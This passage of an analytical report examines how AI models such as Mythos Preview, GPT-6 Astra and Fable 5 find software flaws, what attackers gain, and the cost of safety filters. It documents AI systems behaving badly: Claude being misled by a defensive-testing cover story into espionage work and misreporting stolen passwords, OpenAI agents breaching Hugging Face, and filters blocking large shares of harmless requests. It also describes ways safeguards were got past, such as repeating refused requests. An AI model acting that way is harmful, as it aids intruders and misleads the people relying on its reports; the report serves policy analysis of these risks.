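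The FFmpeg flaw also involves an unexpectedly large number. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, and FFmpeg uses the value 65,535 to mark a position that belongs to no slice. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, FFmpeg treats positions in the slice numbered 65,535 as if they belonged to no slice. The flaw's age shows that it was hard to see, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would also be hard to exploit and did not rate it critical.

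The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. It produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings, at several hundred dollars per unchecked finding. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The FFmpeg search cost about $10,000 over several hundred runs.

The curl project's results were much less dramatic. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) described a scan of curl's 176,000 lines of code that someone else ran for him with Mythos. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms about behaviour that curl already documents. The report also described about twenty bugs that weren't vulnerabilities,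 with barely any errors.

One project is too little evidence for Stenberg's conclusion that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". curl is small and unusually well tested, and other AI tools had already prompted two to three hundred fixes there in the previous eight to ten months, including a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. The easy flaws were therefore gone before Mythos was run on it. Stanislav Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that 12 more vulnerabilities in curl have since been confirmed and await publication, which suggests that Mythos didn't find all the hard ones either. Fort runs AISLE, which sells a competing system and expects credit for finding some of them.

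### Who checked the findings?

For open-source software, Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check what its models report. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real, according to the dashboard of Anthropic (2026). That leaves 367 false alarms among the findings reviewed, a low rate for any method of finding flaws. The figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sends the most serious-looking findings for review first, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590. Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, made a related objection: without the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output, nobody can tell whether the published examples are typical. (Schneier, a well-known writer on security, reportedly advises AISLE.)

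The severity ratings have been less reliable. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By late May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that 62.4% were real and high or critical in severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severely. Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings at the time, while its detailed ledger counted only 202.

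Maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own code, but they also know which parts an attacker can reach, which a reviewer reading one function may not know. If the maintainers' ratings are more accurate, the headline counts of "high- or critical-severity" flaws in open-source software are too high by nearly half.

### Can cheaper models find the same flaws?

AISLE published the best-known test, Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within days of the Mythos announcement. Fort tested eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge by. Mythos Preview costs Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million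 written, according to Anthropic.

The test did not show that those models could have carried out the audit, because AISLE gave each model only the function that contained the flaw, with some background on what the function does. Fort said so plainly, though many people who cited the result did not. The FreeBSD flaw is also easy to recognise once someone has found the right code. The program copies data from the network into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits, which is the same mistake as in the photo viewer.

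Only one of the eight models recovered the whole chain of reasoning behind the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and a second recovered part of it. All eight also had a hint. A penetration tester's essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, points out that AISLE's prompt told the models to consider what happens when the sequence numbers wrap around, which is central to the bug. When AISLE later showed six models the repaired FreeBSD function, only one was right in all three runs. Three reported a vulnerability every time, and in a real audit they would overwhelm the maintainer with false alarms.

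Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, made the task harder in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by giving five models the whole file containing each flaw. Each model had eight attempts per flaw, and none produced a fully correct finding. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. When shown only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw every time and came close on the OpenBSD one. Eight attempts is few, though, compared with the thousand runs in Anthropic's own search of OpenBSD.

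Vidoc Security, another vendor, got a better result from one of the same models. In its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. Vidoc had the model divide the file into sections, 42 in the FreeBSD case, and then sent a separate copy of the model to examine each one. In effect, every function got the close look that AISLE had given only to the vulnerable one. Vidoc still had to know which file contained the flaw, but not which function. It reports a cost of up to $30 per file, so examining all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel this way could cost up to a million dollars. It doesn't report how many false alarms came from sections without the flaw.

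Public models also fell short on two of Vidoc's five cases, FFmpeg and the cryptography library wolfSSL. The wolfSSL flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity. The closest run correctly located a missing check but misidentified which check it was, so it described a much less serious problem. A maintainer who trusted that report might have fixed the wrong thing.

AISLE then scanned a whole codebase, the FreeBSD kernel. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sent every file, about 7.5 million lines in total, to OpenAI's smallest model. The scan flagged hundreds of candidate bugs, and AISLE's staff reviewed the top 30 to 40 using coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. AISLE also reported a 26-year-old memory error that FreeBSD's security team was still investigating. Model fees for all this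 work, including a scan of OpenBSD, were under $100, but that excludes the human review, which was surely the larger expense.

In separate trials on the file with the 17-year-old flaw, OpenAI's smallest model found the flaw in two of three runs, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B found it in all three. AISLE did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw this way. Fort conceded that the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found. *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside attempt by clearbluejar to repeat the FreeBSD result on about 50 files, used two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw on the first run, but clearbluejar qualified that result after a second run.

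AISLE's scan of the whole kernel found flaws that nobody had reported. Such independent discoveries are more convincing than the other tests, in which the testers already knew which flaw they were looking for. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. AISLE credits itself with three FreeBSD security advisories around April and Anthropic with three. AISLE says its system runs on widely available or open-source-derived models. So a specialist company with ordinary models can find some of the flaws that Mythos finds, sometimes earlier, though this doesn't show that a volunteer with the same models could.

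### What happens when only the model changes?

Few tests compare models while holding everything else constant. Carlini and colleagues ran three Claude models once each on about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts outside data) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded each crash on five levels, from a simple crash to full control of the program. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached the top level ten times, and the two older models never did.

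The company was testing its own product, but the pattern is still useful. The newer model found about twice as many places where something goes wrong, and only it turned any of them into full control. Outside testers saw a similar pattern. According to the penetration tester's essay, the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at spotting candidate flaws, especially with source code to read, but thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most uses.

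Semgrep's newer comparison covers a different kind of flaw. Suppose a customer changes the invoice number in a web address from 1041 to 1042 and sees someone else's invoice. The program has failed to check whether the invoice belongs to that customer. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used four codebases in which people had confirmed 144 flaws of this type. These are some of its results:

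| Model | Known flaws found | Reports that were correct | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.4% | 83.3% | $2.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.5% | 80.0% | $18.60 |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.3% | 68.0% | $17.61 |
| Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.17 |

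Mythos came 15th of 17 by the share of flaws found, but this ranking doesn't show that it is a poor auditor. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own scanning product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored it by a different method from the others. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Semgrep reports a cost of $0.23 per correct finding for GLM 5.2, which implies about 19 findings, but 16.0% of the 144 flaws is 23. Mythos found 20, so the two models may have found about the same number.

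The harness mattered more than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws with its best harness as with its worst, a bigger difference than between any two models using the same harness. Semgrep sells one of those harnesses, but Mozilla, which doesn't, also gave its harness much of the credit. Opus 4.8 also did worse than the older Opus 4.7, so newer models aren't reliably better at finding this kind of flaw.

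### Finding is now faster than fixing

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models report in open-source software. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
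| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,450. Some of those reports were only days old in November, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. The November total is also lower than October's because many reports turned out to duplicate Anthropic's other findings (*About this dashboard*, 2026), but maintainers still had to read the duplicates they received.

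Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average probably covers only those 75, which would leave out the flaws that take longest to patch.

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Several told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Over 3,200 of the reports counted in November went to maintainers without an outside firm's check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them that way. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says that curl's maintainers "worked fiercely" through a batch of 45 reports. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The fix suggested in one report would have replaced correct code with a version containing the flaw the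 report described.

Companies that fix their own code move faster. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks using Opus 4.7, an older, publicly available model. That is more than three times the number of patches open-source maintainers are known to have made by November in response to all of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic didn't give the severity of the 2,100, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that having someone ready to fix the code matters more than having the best model.

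Another hundred findings are worth little this month to a volunteer project with a backlog of reports, and they may even do harm. Anthropic said in April that it would publish the details of the flaws it had listed within 135 days of reporting them, so a flaw could become public before it is fixed. One severe finding is still worth having because maintainers can move it ahead of the others, and a clear proof of concept is useful because it shortens their work. A strong model can also help write patches, and it can keep flaws out of the backlog by catching them before software is released. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says many partners use Mythos Preview both to write patches and to check software before release.

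### Which audits would suffer most?

Restricting the strongest models would most hurt audits of large, old and heavily tested software, such as browsers, operating system kernels and cryptography libraries. Fuzzers, human reviewers and earlier models have already removed the easy flaws from this software. The remaining flaws tend to resemble the OpenBSD bug, in which two harmless-looking mistakes combine. Weaker models can sometimes find such a flaw, but they need more attempts and a better harness, and they are more likely to misread what they've found, as in the wolfSSL case. If the software's owner has engineers ready to write fixes, as Mozilla does, losing access to the model would soon lead to fewer repairs.

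Losing access to the strongest models would also hurt work that needs a functioning exploit, such as red-teaming or deciding which of two urgent repairs to make first. Anthropic's test showed the widest gap between model generations on this kind of work, and the penetration tester's essay reports a similar gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5 on the benchmark ExploitBench.

Most everyday auditing would hardly change without the strongest models. Stenberg, though sceptical about Mythos, thinks all modern models are good at finding flaws, and that any project that hasn't yet scanned its code with AI will probably find a huge number. The same goes for reviewing each new change before release, which curl already does with ordinary commercial tools, and for finding access-control mistakes in business software, where Semgrep's results give no reason to wait for Mythos. An open-source project with months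 of unread reports would lose little if it lost access to the model that produced them. Schneier expects Mythos to be weakest on industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking software, which differ from the code it was trained on. If he's right, auditors there would also lose less, though nobody has published a test.

How much a team loses without the strongest models also depends on its skill. AISLE and Semgrep can make up for a weaker model with a better harness because they employ people who build harnesses for a living. A hospital's two-person security team can't do that, but a strong model can partly replace the missing expertise. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. AISLE's free scanner and the tools Anthropic gives to qualifying customers narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled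 teams, but someone still has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

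## What do attackers gain from the same models, and what can they get elsewhere?

The case for restricting a model depends on what attackers would gain from it. Offensive uplift is what a model lets an attacker do that the attacker's other tools don't. Suppose an attacker wants to break into computers through the photo viewer with the missing caption check. A stronger model adds nothing by spotting the missing check if a free model can spot it too, but it adds a great deal if it can take control of the computer when the free model can only crash the viewer.

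Uplift also depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency already employs people who write exploits, so a model that writes them mostly saves the agency time, while an untrained criminal gains a new ability. The uplift from any one model shrinks as other developers release models that do the same work.

A model can help an attacker find flaws nobody knows about, turn known flaws into working exploits, or run a whole intrusion, from a first foothold to control of the network. The capability gap between restricted and freely available models varies a lot across these tasks.

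### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The research group Epoch AI tried to separate the first two kinds of uplift in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

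Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was also giving Glasswing partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so more searching could explain much of the rise. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. That fits the audit results and weakens the case for restriction, because an attacker who needs only one way in can make do with a weaker model and more attempts.

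Newer models may have widened the gap. Irregular, a security company that tests models for their developers, set OpenAI's models 226 tasks on current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of them and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Astra found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database system, let it run its own code on the server. Another was in a browser, though the testers had switched off the sandbox that normally confines a hijacked page. Irregular did this work with OpenAI and withheld the technical details because the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't check the findings yet.

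Attackers can learn about a flaw from the patch that fixes it. Once the photo viewer's maintainer publishes the one-line fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Computers without the update are still vulnerable, and the time it takes to write an exploit gives their owners some protection. A model that writes exploits quickly removes that protection. Epoch AI expects that if Mythos-level skills became widely available, users would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

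Exploit writing is also where open-weight models trailed furthest in the summer of 2026. CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. On average, the most capable closed models managed to run code of their choice on 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

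The benchmark may overstate what the strongest models can do. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis from an Italian consultancy, notes that the score falls to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. A model's training data may include descriptions of old flaws, but an attacker racing to exploit a flaw patched last week wouldn't have that help. Even a model that scores 39% would greatly help someone who can't write exploits at all.

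### The institute's simulated attacks

AISI built a test called The Last Ones to check whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help until it finishes or uses up 100 million tokens.

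Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI received later. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing partners were using the newer version, so 6 in 10 is the better figure for the model Anthropic withheld.

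| Model | Runs finished | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The newer Mythos Preview also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had finished it before.

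The Last Ones is an easy target because nobody monitors the network, it has no defensive software, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also built in a route to the goal. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. Many real organisations have networks like that.

AISI's harder test, Zero Energy, removed some of these weaknesses. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with automated protection on its machines and no planted route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra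 solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, relaying the Guardian, reports that experts spent five months building and securing the range, and that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

Cost matters as much as the success rate. Zorz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 a run, an attacker could try a hundred companies for under $17,000 and would need only one to be as exposed as the simulated company.

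Zero Energy still differs from a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off. A network set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they had no passwords. The simulated company used no cloud services, which is unusual today, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. Most importantly, no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results don't show that a model "could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

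Irregular's tests suggest that evading detection is a separate skill that hasn't improved much. Astra averaged 59% success on long, multi-stage attacks, against 27% for Sol, but the two models scored 52% and 51% on evasion tasks. So the newest models may be much better at breaking into unmonitored networks but only slightly better at breaking into monitored ones.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

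In the best-known case, Anthropic said in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. By Anthropic's account, Claude did most of the hands-on work, people made a few key decisions, and the attackers relied mainly on standard hacking tools. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

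Claude therefore mainly contributed labour, and a capable state group could have done the same work with more staff. Both sides of the dispute can cite the case. The group got past a public model's safeguards with a cover story, which supports tighter restriction. But that model was much weaker than those that companies restricted in 2026, so restricting Mythos would not have prevented the attack. Anthropic did notice the campaign and close the accounts, which no developer could have done if the group had been running an open-weight model on its own computers.

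*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, says that by mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. It doesn't name the model. The report also claims that models can now carry out whole intrusions "in the real world". There is reason to be cautious about that claim, because Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and uses the report to argue for faster spending on AI attack and defence. The report's example is the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents carried out that breach during a test, with no criminal directing them.

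The NCSC has a broader view because victims report attacks to it. It saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Attackers connected models to ordinary hacking tools and let them search the internet for weak systems, try an attack and adapt when it failed. Some of these attacks took services down or gave the attackers a foothold. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses weren't new, and the NCSC said the tools did nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't already do.

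The same article covers the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. Investigators hadn't finished, and the government hadn't named the tools, so the case doesn't yet provide much evidence about whether a restricted model would have mattered.

Most intrusions still don't need an unknown flaw or a clever exploit. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports the NCSC's annual finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, a misused account, or an attack on a public-facing application or a remote service. A model that writes better browser exploits would add little to a phishing campaign. But these figures cover the year to August 2026, so they mostly describe attackers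 without Mythos-class tools and can't show what attackers would do with such tools.

Public cases also give a skewed picture of which models attackers use, because developers can report misuse of the models they host but have no logs from criminals who run open-weight models themselves.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed frontier models on cyber tasks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models that performed about as well. The open-weight models had been released 4 to 7 months after those closed models, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

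The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that tested skills such as finding and exploiting flaws. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro's closest match was Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

The upper figure comes from a range called The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't a leading model for cyber work even then. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few ranges, and it couldn't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

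In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held, a model 4 to 7 months behind could reliably do tasks roughly a third to half as long as a leading model could. The gap in ability could be wider now, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above that trend in April. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will catch up with that jump.

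Lower prices and looser restrictions partly compensate attackers for using open-weight models. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a request, but repeating the request a few times worked. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might do slightly better than AISI did.

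Kimi K3 narrowed the gap soon afterwards, at least on whole intrusions. Moonshot AI released it in mid-July, and it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. One success in ten is weak evidence of a reliable ability, since the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, which is closer to the average for Opus 4.6, a model five months older, than to the 28.5 averaged by the most capable American models.

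Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the same mixture. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly tested model could do at the end of 2025. But it solved none of the tasks on real systems, and Irregular thought it lacked the persistence to turn partial progress into a working attack, more than knowledge of security. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a small gang would probably have to rent computers to run it.

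How far open-weight models lag behind depends heavily on the task, so a single figure can be misleading. By the summer, they had nearly caught up on short exercises and could sometimes take over a poorly defended network. They had not yet produced any of the most serious browser exploits, so nobody yet knows how many months behind they are on those. Fakti.bg reports that, according to AISI, open-weight models may reach abilities comparable to the Astra models' in 2027.

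### Theft, stolen accounts and state-owned models

Attackers could also steal a restricted model instead of waiting for an open-weight model to catch up. A thief who copied the model's parameters could use all of its capabilities without its safeguards, and the developer could never take the copy back. Checking customers' identities does not prevent this kind of theft. Restriction also makes theft more attractive, because a stolen copy is worth more when the model isn't generally available.

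Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is a slower and less complete way to copy a model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 is weak at exploits. That would make sense if the public models it learned from refused to write them. If so, filters on public models hold back rival models as well as individual attackers, but this is a guess about how Moonshot trained its model.

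Stolen or fraudulent accounts are a more ordinary problem than stolen models. An attacker with a standard account still has to get past the safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, which used prompts designed to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. An attacker who keeps trying may still get what he wants, but each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice him. A vetted user's account is more useful to an attacker because it has fewer safeguards. Adding an organisation to an access programme therefore helps more defenders but also creates more accounts worth stealing. If an account is stolen, the developer can at least cut off access, which it can't do with a stolen model.

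Governments can also build their own models and keep them secret. AISI and CAISI can test only models they have access to, so their lag estimates don't cover models that a Chinese or Russian agency might be running privately. A secret Chinese model as good as Astra would have to be well ahead of the best models China's leading companies had released, which seems unlikely but is possible. An agency could also improve a good public model with its own collection of exploits. Restricting American customers would not affect either project.

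### Do attackers already have equal tools?

Critics of restriction often say that attackers already have tools as good as the restricted models. This is close to true for criminals who attack badly maintained systems. They use known weaknesses, which freely available models can already find and try at little cost. The NCSC's account of the autumn attacks and Kimi K3's success on The Last Ones both fit this. A frontier model would finish such an attack in most attempts instead of one in ten. If nobody is monitoring the system, a criminal can simply try again, so the difference is mainly cost. Against a company with a security team, each failed attempt would be another chance of getting caught.

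The claim is also partly true of finding new flaws. Open-weight models with a good harness have found some of the flaws that Mythos finds, and attackers can build harnesses too. But most criminals lack the skill to build one, and Astra's discoveries suggest that the newest closed models again find flaws that slightly older ones miss.

For exploits against well-protected software such as browsers, the published tests contradict the claim. The clearest result is Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 on the skill most important for turning a published patch into an attack. Criminals who can run an operation but can't write a serious exploit or afford to buy one would gain the most. However, the CAISI result dates from the summer, and open-weight models released since then may do better.

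Skilled state groups are the hardest case to judge. They had exploit writers before they had AI, so a restricted model might add little against a single important target. But the model could let a team of twenty specialists work on hundreds of targets at once, and Anthropic's 2025 case suggests that at least one such group wanted to do this. The group used an American closed model even though open-weight models were available, which suggests it didn't think it already had an equally good alternative.

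Another company's public model can weaken a restriction sooner than an open-weight model can. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and finished The Last Ones, a cyber range, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relays AISI's view that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. By August, four publicly released closed models had finished the range. The testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have, so what attackers could get from these models depended on how well those safeguards worked.

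## What do safety filters on public models cost security professionals?

The filters that keep attackers from using a public model's cyber skills also block security professionals who use those skills legitimately. Fable 5 is the best-documented case because Anthropic has published a list of what it intends to block and outside groups have measured what the model refuses in practice.

### What happens to a request

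Safety classifiers check each request to Fable 5 before the model answers, and block any they don't rate safe. When they block a request in Anthropic's own apps, the user gets a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Software that connects to the model directly gets a refusal unless its developer has switched on an automatic retry with Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. The classifiers also check what Fable 5 writes, so a block can come in the middle of a long job.

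An auditor needs that notice because a report that a file has nothing wrong with it is less reassuring from Opus 4.8 than from Fable 5. In the first days after the launch, Anthropic's programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so professional testers had to search their logs to find out which model had replied.

Fable 5 users must also let Anthropic keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its official tests on those terms because some of its questions are secret. A security firm that has promised to keep a client's source code confidential could have the same problem.

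### Why Anthropic blocks requests it thinks are harmless

Classifiers make mistakes, so if Anthropic set the boundary exactly where requests become dangerous, some dangerous ones would get through. It therefore has the classifier block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests blocked as a result. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

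Anthropic said it accepted more false alarms on security requests so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone. It also said the margin limits the damage from jailbreaks, because one that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. The company says the bypass that Amazon reported in June was of this kind.

### The four categories

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains the classifiers to tell apart.

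| Category | What Anthropic intends | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block everything | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, evading antivirus software, smuggling out stolen data, sabotaging power or water systems |
| High-risk dual use | Block until it can limit access to known legitimate users | Penetration testing, red-teaming, bug bounties, exploit development, security tests of industrial, telecoms or payment systems |
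| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols |
| Benign use | Allow, with occasional false alarms | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to see how it works |

Some of the losses are therefore intentional. A bug bounty hunter who works alone and has the software owner's permission still gets Opus 4.8, because the classifier can't detect that permission. Red teams also need some of the prohibited skills, since a simulated attack that sets off every alarm tests very little. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use defence evasion and data exfiltration, but it blocks them because they are common in real attacks and can do a lot of harm.

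The distinction between malware analysis and malware development can also be hard to apply. Malicious programs often do not run when they detect a laboratory machine, so an analyst may alter a sample to make it run. Altering the sample is part of malware analysis, which Anthropic intends to allow, but it is also modifying malware, which Anthropic prohibits.

Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities only when the work is "high-uplift", meaning that other widely available models can't find the same flaws. It doesn't want to block all vulnerability finding, because defenders depend on it. It reasons that if many models can already find a flaw, letting Fable 5 find and fix it helps defenders and gives attackers nothing new. But a jailbroken Fable 5 that reliably found flaws no other model could find would help attackers a great deal.

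This rule is difficult to apply because what "other models" can find depends on how people use them. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in Semgrep's test but found it in Vidoc's. A classifier also can't predict what a search will find, so it has to either classify the request by how it looks or stop the answer once a difficult flaw turns up.

Audits of old, heavily tested software already depend most on the strongest models, so the rule hinders them most. This effect should shrink as other models improve and more flaws fall below Anthropic's threshold.

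### Why most blocks hit harmless work

When few requests are malicious, most of the requests blocked by even an accurate filter are harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. If the filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others, it blocks 990 malicious requests and 49,950 harmless ones.

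| Requests | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

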